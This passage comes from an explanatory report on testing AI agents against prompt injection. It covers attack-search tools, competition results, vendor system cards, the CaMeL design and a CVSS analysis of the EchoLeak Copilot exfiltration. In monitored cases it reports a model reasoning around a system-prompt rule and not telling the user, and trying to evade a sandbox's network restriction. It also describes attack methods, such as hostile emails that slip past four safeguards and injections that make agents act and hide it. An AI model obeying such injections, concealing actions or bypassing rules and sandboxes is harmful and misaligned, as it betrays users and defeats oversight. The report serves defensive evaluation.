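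He et al. tried to measure how much of the range of attack techniques each search tool covers. A language model described how each successful attack text redirected the agent, and a program reduced the descriptions to a short list of basic techniques. Another model then rated, from 0 to 1, how fully that list explained attacks from a separate collection. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's rating levelled off at about 0.20, although the tool kept finding more working attacks. PISmith's rating also stopped improving early. PIPETTE, which earns an extra reward for successful attacks that the list doesn't explain, reached about 0.60.

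PIPETTE's attacks also produced the safest models in all four comparisons. But its collections were the largest, so these results don't show how much of the benefit came from the attacks' variety and how much from their number. He et al. acknowledge the size difference and don't claim that narrow coverage fully explains why PISmith's collection did worse. Nobody has checked the coverage ratings, which come from a model, against human judgment.

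The complete defence, PIPETTE, combines these attacks with a new training method. On Qwen3.6-27B, fixed attacks had an average success rate of 0.48% against PIPETTE and 0.52% against SecOPD, an earlier training defence. But a search with up to 248 attempts per case hijacked the PIPETTE agent in 2 of the 40 cases and the SecOPD agent in 12.

PIPETTE has passed only its developers' own test, as the twelve earlier defences once had. The search in that test used an attacking model with 4 billion parameters and no instructions specific to PIPETTE. It succeeded in only 5 of 40 cases against the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign. Nasr and colleagues reached a 96% success rate against the 70-billion-parameter version, using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the attacker and up to 800 attempts. Part of this gap may come from the smaller target, since small models often fail at the attacker's task even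 when they try it. PIPETTE still needs a test by outsiders with a stronger attacking model.

### Whether real attackers have this much access

A company might object that these testers had more time and information than a criminal would. The studies did give their attackers considerable access.

| Study | What the attacker could see or do | Maximum attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Run the agent at will and see every tool call | 100 per user task in AgentDojo, 20 per OpenClaw skill |
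| Nasr and colleagues, adaptive search | See the agent's responses and, for filters, the filter's confidence score | 800 per case |
| He and colleagues, tests of trained agents | See every tool call and its result | About 250 per case |

The objection about time is weak. When the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of attempts was 13 with no defence and between 14 and 46 with one. Training an attacking model takes far more queries. *PISmith* (2026) reports totals of 32,000 for PISmith and 47,000 for RL-Hammer across 13 benchmarks. A provider might notice that many hostile requests from one account, but it would not see them if the attacker trained against an open model on a private computer.

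Whether an attacker could get the same information depends on the product. Anyone can download Gemini CLI or OpenClaw and watch every tool call, so a criminal can practise under the same conditions as Zhang and colleagues. If a hosted agent hides its tool calls, an attacker can still open an account and see whether a planted email arrives, but has less information about why an attempt failed. The objection is strongest for filters, because a commercial product may reveal only that it blocked a message, and not the confidence score that guided the search. The 90% against Model Armor may therefore be higher than an outsider could achieve.

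Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. Their 96% figure isn't a prediction of how many hostile emails will succeed, but it is a good reason not to give an agent access that would be dangerous if the defence failed.

When a vendor reports a low attack success rate, Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests asking how many distinct techniques the testers covered, how well the agent resisted hundreds of attempts, and how often it still finished its work. Customers should also ask which model wrote the attacks and whether anyone outside the company has repeated the test.

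These questions matter less when code prevents the harmful action. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of their chosen cases.

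## The same attacks on thirteen models, and what that means for code review

A plan fixed in code limits an agent no matter which model it runs on. Without such a plan, the agent's security depends heavily on how well its model resists injections, which varies widely between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) analyses a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Gray Swan ran the competition. The UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI laboratories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, helped with the design or the paper.

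### Attacks that the user doesn't notice

The competition had 41 scenarios. The agent used tools such as email or a home automation system in 18 of them, wrote code in 15, and operated a graphical interface through screenshots in eight. The published success rates leave out four scenarios from a trial round.

Each scenario began partway through a conversation between a user and an agent. Participants could read the conversation, knew which action they had to cause, and could write text in one place, such as the body of an email. In one scenario, the user asked whether any urgent emails had arrived. The participant had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user would then see an ordinary answer and miss the deadline.

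An attack therefore counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply showed no sign of it. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model graded the reply. AgentDojo had avoided model judges because an injection might fool them. Gray Swan reduced this risk by removing the attacker's text from the transcript before the judge received it.

The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios and against Gemini in all of them.

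These rates understate how often the agents did harm, because an attack counted as successful only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those cases. Opus 4.5 hid it in only 24% of cases, so given its official score, it must have taken the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. On these rounded figures, Gemini took the harmful action roughly eight times as often as Opus 4.5, although its official score was 17 times as high.

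In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) argues that real damage at scale depends on the attack going undetected. That is true of a fraud that takes weeks, but an attacker who steals a security code still has it even if the agent mentions the theft afterwards. A company that runs its own tests should therefore record separately whether the agent took the harmful action and whether it concealed it.

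### What self-selected attackers do to the scores

The organisers hid the models' names and gave each participant a random default model, so nobody could set out to embarrass a particular company. These precautions also matter because Anthropic had proposed the competition and its models did best. But participants still chose how to spend their time, which affects the score.

Suppose someone fails 49 times against a model and succeeds on the 50th attempt, a success rate of 2%. If she then sends 50 slightly altered copies of the successful text and all of them work, the rate rises to 51%, although the model's weakness hasn't changed. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so these copies would all count. They also included every attempt in the total but judged only the ones participants submitted, so cautious participants who explored a lot made a model look safer.

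A few skilled people had a large influence on the results. The most widely usable attack involved telling the agent that it was in a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and one person contributed all 63 versions. The paper gives a narrow margin of error for some rates, such as 4.68% to 4.96% for agents that use tools, but this reflects the number of attempts, not the number of people. Because so few people made so many of the attempts, another competition could easily produce a rate outside that range.

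Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge the uneven effort, but point out that most models faced between 130 and 160 participants and that the models' order stayed largely the same throughout. These are good reasons to trust the broad order, but they don't show that one model is 17 times safer than another.

They also describe the rates as an upper bound on what a single injected text can achieve, since real attackers rarely know the whole conversation. However, volunteers of mixed ability made these attempts. In a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, reported by The Decoder, single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, about nine times its competition rate of 0.5%. A company should not treat the competition rate as the most an expert could achieve.

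### Attacks carried from one model to another

After the competition, the researchers selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran each one once against every model that could handle it. This removes the participants' choices from the comparison. Opus 4.5 still had the lowest attack success rate, at 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer the worst, at 45%, compared with 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier and 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B.

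The selection still favours the more resistant models, because they faced few attacks developed against them. The researchers took up to nine attacks for each model and scenario, so most of the attacks had been developed against the vulnerable models and only 44 against Opus 4.5.

The 44 attacks that broke Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. But attacks that broke Qwen never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that work on resistant models exploit a general weakness in how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks are enough for vulnerable models.

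This is a problem for a company that tests with a cheaper model than the one it deploys. If the furniture shop's staging copy ran on Qwen and its public site on Opus 4.5, testers could collect hundreds of working attacks on staging, find that none worked on the public site, and conclude that customers were safe. But they would have learned very little about the attacks that do work on Opus.

Screening attacks on the cheaper staging model would also be a mistake, because testers would discard some dangerous ones. Each of the other models resisted between 19% and 56% of the attacks that had broken Opus 4.5. Some of these failures were due to chance, since many attacks also failed when repeated on the model they had originally broken. If testers must practise on a substitute, a more resistant model is the better choice, although finding a successful attack will take longer.

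### Current figures, with and without safeguards

Developers have since replaced several of the 13 models. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off the filters that some of them run by default, so the competition didn't test everything customers use. Developers fill some of this gap with system cards, which they publish with new models to describe the tests.

In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives results for browser agents with and without safeguards. Testers made ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios, using the software behind Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent product. The model had no protection in half of the runs and auto mode in the rest. Auto mode combines probes that look for injections in incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The table shows results with extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

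| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 | 0.08% | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 | 0% | 0 |

With auto mode on, it hardly mattered which model the agent used. But Anthropic's comparison didn't include Cowork's setup, which always runs the probes, even for users who leave auto mode off. And a company that calls the model from its own software can't assume that it gets auto mode.

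The zeros apply only to browsers. In coding tasks with the probes on, an attacking program given 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios still broke Opus 5 in four of them, compared with 13 without the probes. Anthropic had trained the program on earlier models before running it against the new ones. Attacks on weaker models transferred poorly to other models in the competition, so a program trained directly against Opus 5 might do better. But the program had practised on the same 40 scenarios, which a real attacker could not do.

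Anthropic has released several models since July. Its *System Card* for Fable 5.1 calls that model the company's most robust so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Haiku 5.5, a budget model released in October, largely matched the larger models against adaptive attacks in coding and computer use. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, mostly in graphical interfaces, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). Most of the Haiku tests left out the additional production safeguards.

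OpenAI added injection results to its card for GPT-5.6 in August 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the largest version, Sol, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks. Indirect attacks succeeded much more often, and the order of the three versions is surprising compared with the results Anthropic published for the same models on Gray Swan's benchmark.

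| Version of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's indirect tests, average | Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

A company choosing among the three would pick Luna based on OpenAI's figures and Sol based on Anthropic's. The tests used different attacks and numbers of attempts, so both sets of figures could be correct. But the company's own agent will resemble one test more than the other, or neither.

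Google's customers have had to rely on outsiders for injection test results. When VentureBeat compared developers in mid-2026, it found no injection benchmark in the safety documents for the Gemini 3 series. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their selected attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, about a third of the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's July card includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Anthropic warns against comparing its results directly with those of the other models, because participants had attacked Gemini 3.1 Pro in the competition that supplied the benchmark's texts.

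### Changes that call for a new test

The published figures also show what happens when developers change only one part of a system. In the next table, the rates for Opus 4.5 come from Anthropic's account of its browser defences, the Gemini rates from the competition, and the others from the July card.

| Change | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 replaces Opus 4.8 in a coding agent with thinking on | 7.03% | 0.56% |
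| Thinking turned on, Opus 4.8 as a coding agent | 17.44% | 7.03% |
| Thinking turned on, Opus 4.8 as a browser agent | 17.8% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro operates a graphical interface instead of calling tools | 8.9% | 16.2% |
| Early safeguards added to Opus 4.5 in a browser | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| Improved safeguards replace the early ones | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Turning on thinking made Opus 4.8 safer when it wrote code but more vulnerable when it browsed, and the setting's name was not enough to predict both results. The early safeguards for Opus 4.5 barely helped, yet a customer who asked whether the browser had injection safeguards would have been correctly told that it did.

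A company should therefore repeat its live tests when any of these things change:

- the model version, or the provider that hosts it
- the system prompt
- the thinking setting
- a filter, or the threshold at which it blocks
- the agent's tools, permissions or sources of outside text

After a small change, the company can start by rerunning attacks that once worked. It can also rerun them every night if the provider can change its service without notice.

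The model can even change in the middle of a conversation. When a safety classifier blocks certain requests to Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic included this fallback in its injection tests. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Blocked cybersecurity requests to Fable 5.2 go to Opus 4.8, and blocked biology requests go to Opus 5. Because hostile test messages often look like hacking, testers who think they are attacking Fable may be collecting results for Opus 4.8, so they need to log which model gave each answer.

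Independent testers don't always get the released version either. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, received an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one customers got, as thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

Recent models may also suspect that a staging environment is a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both 5.2 models voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic considers their real-world behaviour harder to predict as a result. If the furniture shop's staging database holds two customers who both live at 1 Test Street, the agent may behave more carefully there than it would with real orders, so realistic invented data would help.

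### What a reviewer can't read in the code

A source reviewer can confirm that the furniture shop's system prompt tells the agent to ignore commands in delivery notes, but not that the model obeys. In the browser tests, Anthropic ran four models in the same product software. Without safeguards, the attack success rate ranged from 0.93% to 31.5% depending on the model, although a reviewer would have seen the same code each time.

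A reviewer also couldn't assume that more capable models are safer. Mythos 5 is more powerful than Sonnet 5, yet nearly 30% of the browser attacks succeeded against it. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates in the competition with the models' scores on a difficult science test and found only a weak relationship, which could be due to chance.

Models sometimes ignore instructions even when nobody is attacking them. While monitoring its own use of Opus 5 before release, Anthropic found a case where the system prompt forbade the agent to fetch web pages with shell commands. In its written reasoning, the agent acknowledged the rule but argued that it didn't apply. It then fetched the page and did not tell the user. Such behaviour was rare, and Anthropic saw attempts to get around classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. But a reviewer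 checking the system prompt would have marked the rule as present and clearly worded.

Live validation can also find weaknesses that nobody would think to look for. The Comet exploit, for example, stopped working when the testers corrected its spelling.

### The argument for relying on code

A supporter of code review can accept all this and draw the opposite conclusion. If the same software leaks data in 1% of attempts with one model and 30% with another, the fault is in the software, which should not allow the leak at all.

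Failed attacks don't prove that the next one will fail. Even after 299 failures in a row, similar attacks could still succeed about 1% of the time, and the result doesn't cover other kinds of attack. A permission check applies no matter what an attacker writes. If the furniture shop's search function returns only the logged-in customer's orders, its reviewer doesn't need to know about simulations, fake reasoning or future techniques.

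Live results also become outdated when the provider changes the model or its filters. A result about the search function holds until a programmer changes that function or something it relies on, and the company can see when that happens. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, which ordinary code does not do.

In another example from Anthropic's monitoring, an earlier snapshot of Opus 5 tried to get around a sandbox's network restriction to search the web. The request failed because the sandbox lacked the weakness that the method needed. The sandbox's builders did not have to predict the model's goal or how it would justify the attempt.

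Dziemian and colleagues, who organised the largest live test described here, also call for building defences into the system's design. They recommend limiting what agents can do and keeping untrusted text away from decisions about which actions to take. CaMeL is the best-known attempt to do this with guarantees.

### How CaMeL separates plans from data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, which divides the agent's work between two language models and an interpreter. The interpreter is ordinary code that runs a program line by line.

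1. A planning model receives the user's request and no outside text. It writes a short program that lists the tool calls needed.
2. The interpreter runs this program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from a piece of outside text, such as an address in an email, the interpreter passes the text to a second model. This model has no tools and can only return data in a fixed format.
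4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it. Anything the program computes from that data inherits the labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with the company's security policies, which are also ordinary code. It then allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

In the furniture shop, an employee asks for a summary of the week's late deliveries, and an attacker has written instructions in a delivery note. The planning model never sees the note. Its program searches the orders, has the second model summarise them and displays the result. The program has no step that sends an email, and nothing in the note can add one.

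If the employee asks the agent to email an apology to every customer with a late delivery, the program does include sending email. The note might then trick the second model into putting other customers' addresses in the message to the attacker. The labels would still show whose records the text came from, so a policy could require that an email to a customer contain only data from that customer's records, which the shop's two simple restrictions did not require.

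So CaMeL guarantees that outside text cannot add actions to the plan and that data cannot flow where the policies forbid. Both guarantees hold even if an attacker controls everything the second model writes, but they depend on the interpreter having no bugs and the company having written the right policies.

In AgentDojo, agents with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for agents without a defence. CaMeL also needs more computation, because the models process more text for the same task. It is poorly suited to requests such as "do whatever my manager asks in this email", because the planning model cannot list the steps before anyone has read the email. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. If these are too strict, users will face constant requests for approval and may start to approve everything.

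CaMeL does not prevent some other attacks. A delivery note can still make the second model report that a sofa arrived on time when it didn't, giving the employee a false summary. Policies about tools or recipients don't prevent this. Information can also leak indirectly. If a program contacts an outside server once for each item on a private list, the server's owner can learn the list's length by counting the requests.

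For the shop, the largest gap is that CaMeL trusts the user, who may be the attacker on the public support page. If a customer asked for somebody else's orders, the planning model would write a program that searches for them. Only a permission check or a policy tied to the login session would stop the request, and the shop needs that check whether or not it uses CaMeL.

Microsoft's FIDES takes a similar approach, blocking indirect injections deterministically by controlling where information can flow, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

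### Choosing the method for each control

Live validation matters more than code review for a system prompt, a filter or a model's training, but not for permission checks. The code contains no evidence about whether a prompt, filter or training will work, but it does show whether a permission check exists. If the model declined to request a forbidden record in a thousand live attacks, a missing check would go unnoticed until someone changed the model. A perfect score against injections also would not have revealed the debug interface that bypassed the model in IBM's tests.

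After reviewing a control in code, testers should also try to break it, usually without involving the model, because reading a check isn't enough to show that it works. Perplexity's block on local files looked complete until Zenity Labs put another prefix in front of the address. Sandboxes can have holes too. The method that failed for Opus 5 resembled one that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had exploited in some of its training environments.

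| Control | Evidence the company needs | Method that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore commands in documents | How often adaptive attacks succeed against the current production model | Live validation |
| Filter that looks for injections | Which inputs pass through it, and how many attacks and harmless texts it blocks | Source review for the inputs, live validation for the rates |
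| Permission check on a tool | Every route to the data includes the check, and forbidden requests fail | Source review, then forbidden requests sent directly to the tool |
| Block on certain commands or addresses | The block covers every form that the software accepts | Source review, then an attempt with each form |
| Sandbox with limited network access | The running system has the intended settings, and code inside cannot get out | Configuration review, then escape attempts from inside |
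| User approval | The screen shows the real action, and people reject harmful ones | Source review, then trials with users |
| CaMeL | The interpreter and policies have no gaps, and users can still get their work done | Source review and attempts to break the policies, then live trials of ordinary tasks and false summaries |

If a company can afford both methods, the source review should come first. The reviewers can tell the live testers which tools could still do damage if the model obeyed an attacker, and the testers can focus on those. At the furniture shop, once the search function checks whose order it returns, the testers would gain little from spending a week persuading the agent to ask for another customer's order.

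## EchoLeak and the rating of severity

Testers have to rate the severity of each weakness they find so that the company knows what to fix first. They commonly use a score from 0 to 10 that security specialists designed for ordinary software. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft gave it a score of 9.3, but its score in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, is 7.5.

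### How an email could get company data out

Copilot answers an employee's questions about work by searching their mailbox, files and team chats for relevant text, then passing the results to a language model along with the question. Outsiders can't use a company's Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, and a later search may pick up that email together with confidential documents.

Ravia (2025) describes the attack for Aim Labs in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. The email contained instructions for its reader to take the most sensitive information available and add it to a web address on the attacker's server. They had no effect until the employee asked Copilot about a subject the email seemed to cover. Aim Labs made this more likely by writing one long email with sections on many ordinary office subjects, such as staff leave,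 and repeating the instructions in each.

Four safeguards failed in turn.

| Safeguard | What it was for | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Blocks emails that contain instructions for Copilot | The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
| Link removal | Deletes links to outside websites from Copilot's answers | The code recognised the usual way of writing a link in Markdown but missed a less common one |
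| Content security policy | Lists the sites from which the browser may load images | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch content from any address it received |
| Source references | Show the employee which documents an answer used | The email told its reader never to refer to it |

A link would have required the employee to click on it, so Aim Labs had the model write an image into its answer. Because browsers load images automatically, the request carrying the data went out as soon as the answer appeared. Aim Labs first got around the image policy through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, but this worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Using the Teams service instead removed the need for an invitation.

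The classifier and the source references depend on how a model behaves, but the link removal and the image policy are ordinary code. A source reviewer could have listed the ways to write a Markdown link and compared them with the filter, or checked whether any approved site fetches content from other sites. Fixing only the Teams service would have left an attack that needed one click.

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click vulnerability in a major AI application to cause concrete damage. That claim depends on the attack working without a click. Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack that researchers had already shown in a dozen products, in which a model puts private data into a link and the user clicks on it.

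### Microsoft's fix

Microsoft made initial repairs in April 2025 and finished the fix in May, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). It made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips the less common links and embedded images from incoming external content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep Copilot away from external messages.

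Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs made the attack public. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the text, in which Microsoft says that it has fully mitigated the vulnerability, that users do not need to act, and that nobody had exploited it.

Aim's accounts differ on whether customers could have protected themselves earlier. Ravia writes that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a shorter page for customers, says organisations can configure Copilot to disregard external emails. If that setting worked, companies that had turned it on were much safer than the rest, although all of them would have seen the same severity score.

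### Calculating the 9.3

The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, a non-profit organisation for security response teams. A scorer chooses a value for each of eight base metrics, and a formula turns the choices into a number. The scorer also records the choices as a line of abbreviations, called a vector, so that others can check the score. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, reproduces the vectors from Microsoft and the NVD. Both contain AV:N, which means that an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network. The table explains all the choices.

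| Metric | Microsoft's choice | Number in the formula | The NVD's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network | 0.85 | Same |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | 0.77 | Same |
| Privileges required (PR) | None | 0.85 | Same |
| User interaction (UI) | None | 0.85 | Same |
| Scope (S) | Changed | Selects the formula | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality (C) | High | 0.56 | Same |
| Integrity (I) | Low | 0.22 | None (0) |
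| Availability (A) | None | 0 | Same |

The formulas appear in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*. The first four metrics describe how easily an attacker can use the flaw:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The last three describe the damage, which the formula first combines into one figure:

Combined damage = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

Because Microsoft chose a changed scope, the impact is

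Impact = 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)^15 = 4.717

A changed scope also multiplies the total by 1.08:

Base score = 1.08 × (3.887 + 4.717) = 9.29

CVSS always rounds up to one decimal place, which gives 9.3.

Microsoft's full vector has three more entries, for conditions that can change over time. They record an official fix, a confirmed report and "unproven" exploit code. Together they lower the score to 8.1. The "unproven" rating is odd, since Aim Labs had built a working demonstration before it contacted Microsoft.

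### Why the NVD arrived at 7.5

The NVD's analysts agreed with Microsoft on six of the eight metrics. With an unchanged scope and no damage to integrity, the combined damage is 0.56 and the calculation is shorter:

Base score = 6.42 × 0.56 + 3.887 = 7.48, rounded up to 7.5

Changing only the scope in the NVD's vector would raise the score to 8.6, and changing only the integrity impact would raise it to 8.2. Making both changes would close the whole gap and move EchoLeak from "High" to "Critical" on the CVSS scale.

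Neither vector comes with reasons, but the definitions in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* suggest what they may have been. The scope changes when a flaw in one component affects resources that a different security authority controls. The scope has changed here if one treats Copilot as one component and the mailbox and file store as others, each with its own access rules. But Copilot reads those files with the employee's own permissions inside the same Microsoft 365 account, so a single authority arguably controls everything.

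Integrity means that information is trustworthy. The attack altered no stored file, which supports the NVD's choice. Microsoft may have counted Copilot's answer as altered information, because the attacker inserted an image into it and hid the email that had influenced it. Ravia describes a "complete compromise" of Copilot's data integrity. A scorer who took that phrase literally would rate integrity High, which would raise the score to 10.0.

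Both scorers may also have accepted the "zero-click" label too readily when they rated user interaction as "None". Under FIRST's definition, that rating means an attacker can exploit the flaw without any user taking part. Reddy and Gujral list as a condition of the attack that the victim asks Copilot something at least occasionally. If that counts as taking part, Microsoft's score falls to 8.2 and the NVD's to 6.5. "None" is understandable, since the victim only has to use the product normally, but CVSS 3.1 has no value between "None" and "Required", which covers actions such as opening a malicious attachment. CVSS 4.0 adds one, called passive interaction. It also drops the scope metric and rates damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems.

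### What the score leaves out for an agent

The base score doesn't include an attack's success rate. The closest metric is attack complexity, which is low if an attacker "can expect repeatable success" and high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. That distinction suits a conventional flaw that works every time once the attacker has the right input. An injection may work in 90% of attempts or in 5%, but the scorer can only rate its complexity as low or high. Rating EchoLeak's complexity as high instead of low would reduce Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 7.5. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the long email for questions on various topics but doesn't give a success rate, so readers can't tell how well "low" describes the attack.

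FIRST describes the base metrics as constant over time and across users' environments. For an agent, a change of model can make that untrue, as Anthropic's browser tests showed. According to Ravia, Copilot ran on GPT-4 when Aim Labs attacked it. If Microsoft had switched to a more resistant model and changed nothing else, the CVSS vector would probably have stayed the same while the danger fell.

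The damage also depends on what each customer has connected to Copilot. EchoLeak could expose anything in the text the model was working with, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had retrieved, which might be the holiday rota at one company and the terms of an unannounced merger at another. CVSS assumes a reasonable worst case, then lets customers adjust the score with environmental metrics. A customer whose Copilot could reach only unimportant documents might lower the confidentiality damage from high to low, which reduces the score from 9.3 to 7.2 before any adjustment for the fix. Few people outside the company could make this adjustment, and the published score is usually only the base score.

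CVSS also handles user approval badly. It uses the same value, "Required", for a user who clicks on a harmless-looking link and for one who reads a complete email and approves sending it. An agent that asks before sending each email is much safer than one that doesn't, provided that people reject the bad ones, but whether it asks may depend on each customer's settings. Approval would have made no difference in EchoLeak because Copilot only displayed an answer, and products don't normally ask permission for that.

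### An attack that works in 2% of attempts

In an invented example, the furniture shop adds an agent that reads emails from suppliers and updates delivery dates. An attacker posing as a supplier sends an email with hidden instructions. In 2% of attempts, the agent sends the attacker the shop's entire customer list. In the other 98%, it files the email as an ordinary query, and nobody reviews it later.

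The agent resists the attack almost every time, but the attacker can send an email every hour at no cost. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 98% after 200 emails, or just over eight days. If one succeeds, the shop loses the same customer list as it would to an attack that worked the first time. A tester who calls the problem minor because the agent usually resists might therefore underrate it. Marking the complexity as high, with the NVD's other choices for EchoLeak, would reduce the score from 7.5 to 5.9, which is "Medium".

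A better filter might cut the rate to 0.2%. The attacker would then need 2,000 emails for the same chance, which would take about 12 weeks at one an hour, or less at a faster rate. The extra time helps only if the shop uses it, for example to notice the emails.

Limits on the attacker matter more here than the success rate of a single email. In the next table, the rate stays at 2% and only what happens after a failure changes.

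| What the shop does | Chance that the attacker ever succeeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and the attacker stops after 200 emails | 98% |
| Staff notice one failed attempt in ten and block the attacker for good | 17% |
| Code blocks the attacker for good after five attempts | 10% |

These limits are hard to enforce against email because an attacker can change the sender's address. Testers should therefore check that a block still works against a new address before they lower the severity because of it. A low rate is a better reason for a lower rating when every attempt requires money or effort from the attacker, such as a paid order or a visit to the shop.

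Vendors and their customers may also reach different answers. If an attacker sends one such email to each of 10,000 companies that use the same product, each company faces a 2% risk, which its managers might accept for a while, but the vendor should expect about 200 thefts.

### The OWASP and Microsoft schemes

OWASP, the security community behind the agent risk list, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to cover some of these gaps. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. According to AI Era's *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, the system starts from CVSS 4.0 and adds factors that can make a flaw worse in an agent, such as how independently the agent acts and which tools it can use. Like CVSS, it produces a score from 0 to 10. AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability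 Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) reports that an earlier draft also included non-determinism among these factors.

So the same injection can score higher in an agent that sends email by itself than in one that only drafts it. That is an improvement, but a factor for non-determinism does not measure how often an injection succeeds. Two agents may both behave unpredictably even though one obeys an injection thirty times as often as the other. The extra factors also give scorers more to disagree about.

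Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems uses words such as "Critical" or "Important". Microsoft's ratings of three other Copilot flaws suggest that severity depends partly on whether the victim has to do anything. The security research company STAR Labs gives these ratings on its pages *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) and *CVE-2026-42827* (2026).

| Flaw | CVSS base score | User interaction | Scope | Microsoft's word |
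|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59252 | 9.3 | None | Changed | Critical |
| CVE-2026-42827 | 7.5 | None | Unchanged | Critical |
| CVE-2026-26133 | 7.1 | Required | Unchanged | Important |

The flaws scored 7.5 and 7.1 are nearly equal in number, but Microsoft gave them different severity labels. A customer who first fixes everything scored above 9 would leave CVE-2026-42827 for later, while one who goes by the label "Critical" would start with it. Its base vector is identical to the one the NVD chose for EchoLeak. Microsoft may have adopted the NVD's view of scope, or the flaw may have been of a different kind. The public description is one sentence long and doesn't show which.

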